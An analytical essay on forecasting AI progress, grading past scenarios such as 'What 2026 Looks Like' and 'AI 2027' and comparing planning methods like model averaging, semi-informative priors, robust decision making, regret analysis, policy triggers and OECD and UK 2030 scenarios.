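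Panelists who gave high probabilities often said that mathematics is easy to verify, and that Google DeepMind had described itself as close to solving a prize problem, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Another company's agents solved that problem. Panelists who gave low probabilities often argued that AI of the current kind could only recombine known techniques, and that a prize problem would need a new design. The Navier–Stokes proof partly supports the first half of that argument, because the agents extended a strategy that people had invented, but extending it was enough to solve the problem.

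Even the most direct evidence, a model's own attempt at the problem, gave little warning that the Riemann hypothesis would soon be proved. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. The proof came about three months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. By then they had known about the Navier–Stokes proof for two months.

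Even so, 20% was a reasonable answer in 2025, since events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. The experts' views also varied widely around the median. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The outcome was about five times as likely under the first view as under the second, which is useful evidence, but only about one topic.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*, claim by claim

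A written scenario makes many forecasts at once and describes how they fit together. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, over a weekend workshop, as a year-by-year account of the following five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, went through its claims on December 1:

| Claim in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reason, then work as agents and in teams | Right |
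| By 2023, AI earns enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million | Right |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Right |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies control what they say | Right |
| AI propaganda surges | Much less than expected |
| The internet splits into separate ideological systems | Wrong |
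| AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Wrong as described |
| AI persuasion changes people's political views | Probably wrong |

The first claim is the most impressive because it described a sequence of developments in the right order more than a year before ChatGPT. In the year the claim was made, the forecasters Jacob Steinhardt paid greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

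Nardo concludes that forecasters are good at technology and bad at politics, because they can extend a trend line for computing power but not for public opinion. That is plausible, but the table suggests a more specific error. In all four misses, Kokotajlo overestimated how much AI would change politics and culture by 2026. A prediction that politics would carry on much as before would have been right on all four. He seems to have been right about how capable the systems would become but wrong about how strongly people would react.

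The list also has weaknesses as a scorecard. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, and Nardo selected the claims after seeing what happened. Some verdicts rest on Kokotajlo's own account in an interview. The claim about chatbots' feelings is at least as much about culture as about technology. The five successes are closer to one correct forecast than to five, because most of them follow from one assumption, that companies would keep making language models larger and that this would keep working. It was a good assumption, and fewer people held it in 2021.

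### *AI 2027*, behind schedule and ahead of it

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, contains more numbers, so it is easier to grade. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They expressed each result as a pace, so a development that was predicted to take six months but took twelve has a pace of 0.5.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
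|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up research on algorithms | Rising during 2025 | Behind |
| Growth in computing power | Rising | Mostly on pace |

The valuation shows how pace is calculated. It was $300 billion in April 2025, and the scenario predicted it would reach $500 billion in about two months. It took about six months, so it grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

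Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the measures into a pace of about 65%, but the figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. They averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging all the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In July, after more data came in, a preliminary update raised the main figure to about 75%.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take place 32 to 49 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would take place from about August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even the 65% dates were slightly too early, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

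They also judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on schedule. For example, it correctly predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but few people would use them. The grading was generous in places, and outsiders might have been stricter. The scenario described coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs, which Lifland and Kokotajlo admit was not especially common, but they still counted the passage as correct in spirit. The scenario was plainly wrong about China. It had the government bringing the country's AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026, but Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

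#### The wrong curve on the graph

One of the grades depends on a mistake in a graph. When the forecasters released *AI 2027*, they shared a chart of METR's time horizons with a curve showing how the horizon would grow if the scenario came true. The curve was supposed to represent their forecasting model, but the model did not produce it, and it rose too steeply.

Whether the 80% time horizon was growing faster or slower than forecast depends on which version of the forecast it is compared with. It was growing at 1.04 times the expected pace compared with a central path from the model, using settings that matched the scenario's speed, and at 0.66 times the expected pace compared with the published curve.

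Both comparisons are legitimate, the first as a test of what the model implied and the second as a test of what readers were shown. Someone who had planned around the published curve would have expected long tasks to become possible much too soon, even though the underlying model was nearly right.

#### Five months ahead

In July 2026, events were moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. But in November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the scenario did not reach until five months later.

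The two results are compatible because a scenario can be too fast on most measures and too slow on one. The July figure averages many measures, such as test scores, company valuations and computing power, while the November figure covers only the effect of AI on research. That effect reached the level the scenario predicted 19 months after publication instead of 24, which is about 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

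AI that helps researchers today improves the models that companies will release months from now, so a speed-up in research should appear before higher test scores do. Public scores also left out Anthropic's unreleased models.

Events are now ahead of schedule on the measure that matters most for the rest of the scenario, whose later chapters depend on AI taking over AI research. This measure is also the least certain, because the 1.7 rests on METR's uncertain estimate of Anthropic's pace and its guess about AI's share of the increase. In February the same measure was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The shift from behind to ahead in nine months may reflect the difficulty of measuring research as much as the speed of research.

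If the November figure is right, the scenario also did better here than the more carefully built model that replaced it. The scenario missed the date by only five months, while the newer model had made this result look very unlikely.

### How many outcomes a track record needs

Suppose a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions, each of which a coin toss would get right half the time, and is right on 70% of them in the long run. How many answers would it take to show that this is skill? Statisticians commonly ask for a test that a coin would pass only 5% of the time and that the skilled forecaster would pass 80% of the time. The number of questions is then

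$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.7 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 37$$

The forecaster would need to get at least 24 of the 37 right. Five of the nine claims on Nardo's list were right, and guessing by coin flips would get at least five right half the time.

It is unfair to compare a scenario with a coin toss, because predicting the size of the largest training run three years ahead is much harder than calling heads or tails. Five successes out of nine may be a very good result, but nobody can say how good without stated probabilities.

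The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent, and in AI they are not. If the average correlation between being right on one question and being right on another is $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Even a small correlation raises the requirement quickly:

| Average correlation | Questions needed |
|---|---|
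| 0 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 59 |
| 0.02 | 140 |
| 0.027 or more | No number is enough |

The last row follows from the formula, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.3, which seems modest for questions that all depend on progress in language models, a thousand correct answers would provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

Establishing anyone's skill at long forecasts therefore requires outcomes from different periods, with different causes, and not just more questions about the same few years. If each decade provided one independent test of ten-year forecasts, there would have been six tests since Simon's prediction, and 37 tests would take 370 years.

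When forecasters disagree sharply, they can learn a lot from a few outcomes. If one gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 2%, and it happens, the result favours the first by 25 to one. This is why the few mathematics forecasts are informative. Their outcomes count heavily against the view that current methods could not solve such problems for decades, but they cannot show whether the people who expected the proofs will also be right about robots, jobs or governments.

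## Planning under deep uncertainty

Nobody has a long enough record to show which ten-year model of AI progress is reliable, so planners have to act without an agreed model. They can combine the rival models into a single probability or look for policies that work acceptably well whichever model is right.

### Averaging models

A forecaster who cannot choose between models can give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and average their probabilities:

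$$P(T) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(T)$$

Here $P_i(T)$ is the chance of an event by year $T$ under model $i$, and $w_i$ is that model's weight. To use invented numbers, the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by the end of 2036 might be 5% under a model based on how rarely such breakthroughs happen, 40% under a steady trend line, and 90% under a model in which AI speeds up its own development.

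| Weights (rarity / steady trend / feedback) | Combined chance by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 24% |
| One third each | 45% |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 67% |

Three forecasters who accept the same models can therefore give answers anywhere from 24% to 67%, depending on how they weight them. Existing data don't determine the weights, because curves that fit METR's past horizons equally well give forecasts that differ by years. Lifland also relied on judgement to weight exponential, faster and slower growth.

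New data can shift the weights. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability its model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the three models assign probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% to agents completing month-long research projects by the end of 2028, and agents do so. The most cautious forecaster's weights move from 60/30/10 to 20/50/30, and the boldest forecaster's from 10/30/60 to about 1/21/77. If the models' figures for 2036 stay the same, the two forecasters' probabilities become 48% and 78%. The gap between them narrows only from 43 percentage points to 30, even with a result this informative.

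### Priors built from little evidence

One of the models in such an average can be a prior, a probability someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

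Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After $n$ failures, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at $1/(n+2)$. With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of AGI is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the rule also implies, absurdly, that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year.

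Davidson therefore replaced that 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, $1/X$. With Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures lower the estimate, the chance of success in the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{X+n+m-1}$$

| First-year chance | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% |
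| 1 in 300 | 4% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

Davidson favoured a first-year chance of AGI between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on other ambitious technologies that scientists have seriously tried to build. Counting calendar years gave a central estimate of 4% for AGI by 2036. Counting researchers' working years instead raised it to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. Davidson then averaged these versions using weights "set using intuition", including some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%. Other settings that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

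A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, called the method useless because a "first trial" has no sensible probability. Davidson had already argued that the method doesn't need trials, since a forecaster can get the same answers by assigning probabilities directly to the total effort AGI will take. This is a good reply about the mathematics, but the forecaster still has to guess how much effort AGI might take.

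The larger problem today is that the estimates in the table's last column drop from 2020 to 2026 despite extraordinary progress, because the method counts each year without AGI as a failure, regardless of any advances made that year. Davidson meant the result as a prior to be updated with other evidence, and there is now so much evidence that the prior should have little influence on a forecast for 2036. It is still useful as an argument against extreme doubt. In Davidson's framework, someone who in 2020 gave AGI by 2036 less than about a 5% chance must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

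### Robust decision making

Planners who cannot agree on probabilities can still compare policies. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method from RAND called robust decision making. Ordinary planning starts with a best forecast and asks which policy suits it. Robust decision making starts with the policy and looks for the futures in which it fails:

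1. Planners list their goals, the policies open to them and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions on a computer.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes.
4. Planners revise the policies to cope with those conditions, compare the costs of doing so, and repeat the process until they are satisfied.

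RAND used the method with a water agency in Southern California, whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The failures came mainly when three conditions, each of which did little harm alone, occurred together: less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected.

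The agency did not have to settle how likely that combination was. Keeping the same early investments, but checking the gap between supply and demand every five years and acting if it grew too large, cut the number of failures to about 30. With some extra recycling and water storage, it fell to 25. (The original 120 failures did not amount to a 60% chance of failure, because the simulations covered a range of assumptions without any agreement on how likely each was.)

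The second step is harder for people planning for AI than for water planners, whose models rest on well-understood physics and decades of records. Nobody has a trustworthy simulation of how a society would respond to AI that can do most office work, so for now people planning for AI mostly have to write down rough costs by hand.

### A worked example with regret

Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for AI that can do most office work. It can wait, prepare in stages, or start a crash programme now. The table gives the total cost of each policy in billions of dollars, including the harm from being unprepared. All the numbers are invented.

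The figures in brackets are regrets. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.

| Policy | AI arrives in 2029 | 2034 | 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (70) | 40 (20) | 5 (0) | 70 |
| Build in stages | 60 (30) | 20 (0) | 15 (10) | 30 |
| Crash programme | 30 (0) | 35 (15) | 45 (40) | 40 |

Choosing the policy with the smallest largest regret, a rule known as minimax regret, favours building in stages. It needs no probabilities. Choosing by expected cost does need them, and the choice then depends on the forecaster:

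| Chances of 2029 / 2034 / 2045 | Wait | Build in stages | Crash programme | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 15% / 80% | 15.0 | 18.0 | 42.8 | Wait |
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 47.5 | 30.5 | 36.5 | Build in stages |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 72.5 | 43.5 | 33.0 | Crash programme |

The forecasters in the top and bottom rows are unlikely to agree on a date, but they could agree to build in stages. By their own estimates, this would cost $3 billion and $10.5 billion more, respectively, than the policies they prefer. Adopting the other side's preferred policy would cost them about $28 billion and $40 billion.

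The table can also show how much of the disagreement affects the choice of plan. If 2029 and 2045 were the only possible dates, building in stages would be cheapest whenever the chance of 2029 was between 20% and 50%. Two officials who put that chance at 25% and 45% would therefore find the same plan cheapest.

A serious weakness of minimax regret is that adding one future, however unlikely, can reverse the choice. Suppose we add arrival in 2027, with costs of 110, 95 and 40. The largest regrets become 70, 55 and 40, so the crash programme becomes the choice. Analysts using robust decision making would treat this as a reason to revise the staged plan. If the government pays for spare capacity to speed up at the first warning, the revised plan's costs for the four dates might be 65, 45, 25 and 20. Its largest regret would then be 25, the lowest of all, but only if the warning comes in time.

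A table like this also leaves out effects that nobody can estimate. Sarma and colleagues note that premature regulation can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. They also warn that the argument for being prepared can justify almost any level of spending if a planner takes it far enough.

### RAND's recommendations for AI

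Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI, without the simulations. They recommend that governments treat AI forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that war because it is plausible and would be terrible, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability.

Some preparations are worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Other policies depend on the timing. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumptions about timing openly and review them as evidence comes in.

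They also match each kind of policy to its own evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests before release, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue steadily whatever the forecasts. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance, so they have to start before the losses occur.

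Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask conditional questions, like those in METR's small trial, and monitor progress with several imperfect indicators that they update continuously. Annual reviews are too slow; in 2025, the International AI Safety Report needed two updates between annual editions. The most important indicator is how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies can measure this best, but each has reasons not to share its results unless its rivals do too.

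### Testing one of the triggers

A trigger is an observable event that planners choose in advance as a signal to reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two examples: AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

Whether agents had met the software trigger by December 2026 depends on details that the wording leaves open. If "multi-week" means at least 80 hours of human work, the evidence from earlier sections gives these dates:

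| Reading of the trigger | Evidence | Date met |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-verify projects, with poor code allowed | Redwood Research's agents did what looked like 3–12 months of useful work on each of two projects | Early 2026 |
| METR's tasks, 50% success | About 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | About March 2027, if the trend holds |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 3.1 hours in April 2026, with the same doubling time | About September 2027, if the trend holds |
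| Ordinary software work, to an employer's standard | Maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed automated tests | No clear date |

Even under the most lenient reading, counting the trigger as met is slightly generous, because Redwood's agents needed some human guidance. But the trigger calls only for a review, which takes little effort, so planners should treat it as met. If it called for something much more demanding, such as emergency legislation, one of the stricter readings would make more sense.

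The research trigger has probably not fired. OpenAI's 46% success rate in October covered only short tasks that its staff chose to hand over, and Anthropic still depended heavily on its researchers. A trigger should be as precise as the resolution rule of a forecasting question, specifying the kind of work, the success rate, the amount of human help allowed and who decides whether it has fired.

### Official scenarios for 2030

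Governments have also published sets of scenarios without probabilities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has one of the most detailed. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four futures, illustrated partly with METR's time horizons:

| Scenario | Growth of the time horizon | Tasks AI can complete in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
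| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | Software tasks of 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Software tasks of 2 days |
| Progress continues | Keeps doubling every seven months | Many digital tasks of about a month |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Software tasks of more than a month |

These units are easy to misread. Hobbs and colleagues define a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work. Their two days also appear to be 24-hour days, so the task would take a person more than a working week.

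The OECD's analysis used information only up to October 2025, so its software figures for the slowest scenario were out of date almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6, released the month the OECD published the analysis, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and by November the best models were close to the figure that the "slows" scenario gives for mid-2030. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 730 hours in early 2028. The slower scenarios as a whole are still possible, because they also cover robotics, creativity and social skills, and progress could still stop at a higher level.

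The date of the fastest scenario depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling took 30% less time, the scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037.

The OECD's scenarios score AI from 1 to 5 on metacognition and critical thinking, which is close to measuring self-checking. A score of 5 is roughly human level. AI scored 2 in late 2024, and by 2030 it would still score 2 if progress stalled, 3 if it slowed and 5 if it accelerated. In a variation on the "stalls" scenario, AI gets better at solving programming and mathematics problems but stays at 2 for metacognition. Planners who assume that the two abilities improve together would overlook that scenario.

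Four months later, Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios that replaces one from 2023. AI continues to improve in all five, even the slowest. Two have the same slow technical progress but different effects. In "Slow Burn", limited use keeps job losses to certain sectors, and security measures contain most harms. In "Open Frontier", wider use causes considerable job losses, and security measures struggle to contain harms. A labour ministry may find that contrast more useful than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

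### Missing probabilities and late triggers

Both sets of scenarios omit the likelihood of each future. Readers may then treat all the futures as equally likely, or settle on the most comfortable one. Someone who treated the four OECD scenarios as equally likely would have given a 25% chance to software progress stopping at a level that AI had already passed.

When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected in 2030, the answers fell between "slows" and "continues", although all the experts considered a wide range of futures plausible. Planners can also revise scenarios as news arrives. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) looks 36 months ahead, weighs three projections of progress and uses AI to monitor developments, with human experts reviewing the results. Planners may also need only a rough probability. In the regret example, they only needed to know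 whether the chance of an early arrival was between 20% and 50%.

Triggers have a different problem, which is that they can fire too late. Suppose a government needs $L$ months to prepare for agents with a horizon of $H$, and the horizon doubles every $D$ months. It has to start when the horizon reaches

$$h = H \times 2^{-L/D}$$

Suppose a government needs two years to prepare for agents that can complete a 2,000-hour project, about one work-year. If the length of project that agents can complete doubles every seven months, preparation should start when they reach about 186 hours, but if it doubles every 3.6 months, preparation should start at only about 20 hours. The best models probably passed 20 hours around August 2026. At the faster rate, a government waiting for agents to complete multi-week projects would already be late, and later still if companies keep their best models unreleased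 for months.

Governments should use triggers only for measures they can carry out quickly, and start the slow ones now. Sarma and colleagues broadly agree, though they admit that on the shortest timelines much of what they recommend would not be ready in time.

Sarma and colleagues value indicators mainly as a way to structure regular reviews, because they doubt that governments would obey automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and none of them alone led to a dramatic change in policy. Their approach is realistic, but it gives up much of the benefit of a trigger, which is that people agree on a response before they have a reason to delay it.

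### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A published forecast can also affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry adopted the trend as a plan, and Gordon Moore described it as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the trend. Forecasts of imminent AGI could similarly attract money and talent that bring it closer.

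Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong by changing what people do. Suppose the chance of a major AI accident by 2030 is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points of published risk prompt precautions that lower the chance by 5 points. Publishing 60% cuts the real chance to 30%, so the forecast is far too high. Publishing 40% cuts it to 40%, which makes 40% the only accurate figure to publish. An accurate forecast is possible in principle, but the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react.

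A simpler solution is to say which reactions the forecast leaves out, as the AI Futures Project now does for a deliberate slowdown. Britain's scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can use the scenarios to test their policies.

### When politics matters more than trend lines

Nardo judged forecasters worse at politics than at technology, and argued on December 1, 2026, that politics, economics and culture would increasingly determine how AI develops. Nardo's examples include whether the United States and China will race or negotiate, whether job losses will cause a populist backlash, and whether tensions over Taiwan will disrupt the supply of chips. Nardo also sees forecasts becoming less precise. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario described a single path, while *AI 2027*, a much larger effort, came with broad probability distributions for a shorter period.

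Less precision could also be a sign of better forecasting, since the 2021 scenario gave no probabilities. But Nardo's main point is hard to dispute. Several of these events could change the pace of AI progress, and a time-horizon trend contains no information about whether they will happen.

Robust decision making offers a partial answer by treating politics as one more uncertain input. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a programme that backed private insurance against terrorism. The cost to taxpayers depended partly on whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners after an attack, which nobody could predict. Two government agencies assumed Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded the programme would cost taxpayers money.

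RAND's analysts instead tried every level of compensation from 0% to 100%, along with thousands of combinations of 16 other uncertain quantities. Lempert and colleagues report that the programme saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions, and that almost any level of compensation above zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the programme.

That case was unusually convenient because a single number between 0 and 100 could represent the political uncertainty. Relations between the United States and China have no such scale, and planners may not think of the reaction that matters most. They can still test a policy against both a race and a treaty. For example, the ability to evaluate AI systems would help a government avoid deploying dangerous models during a race and check that others were complying under a treaty.
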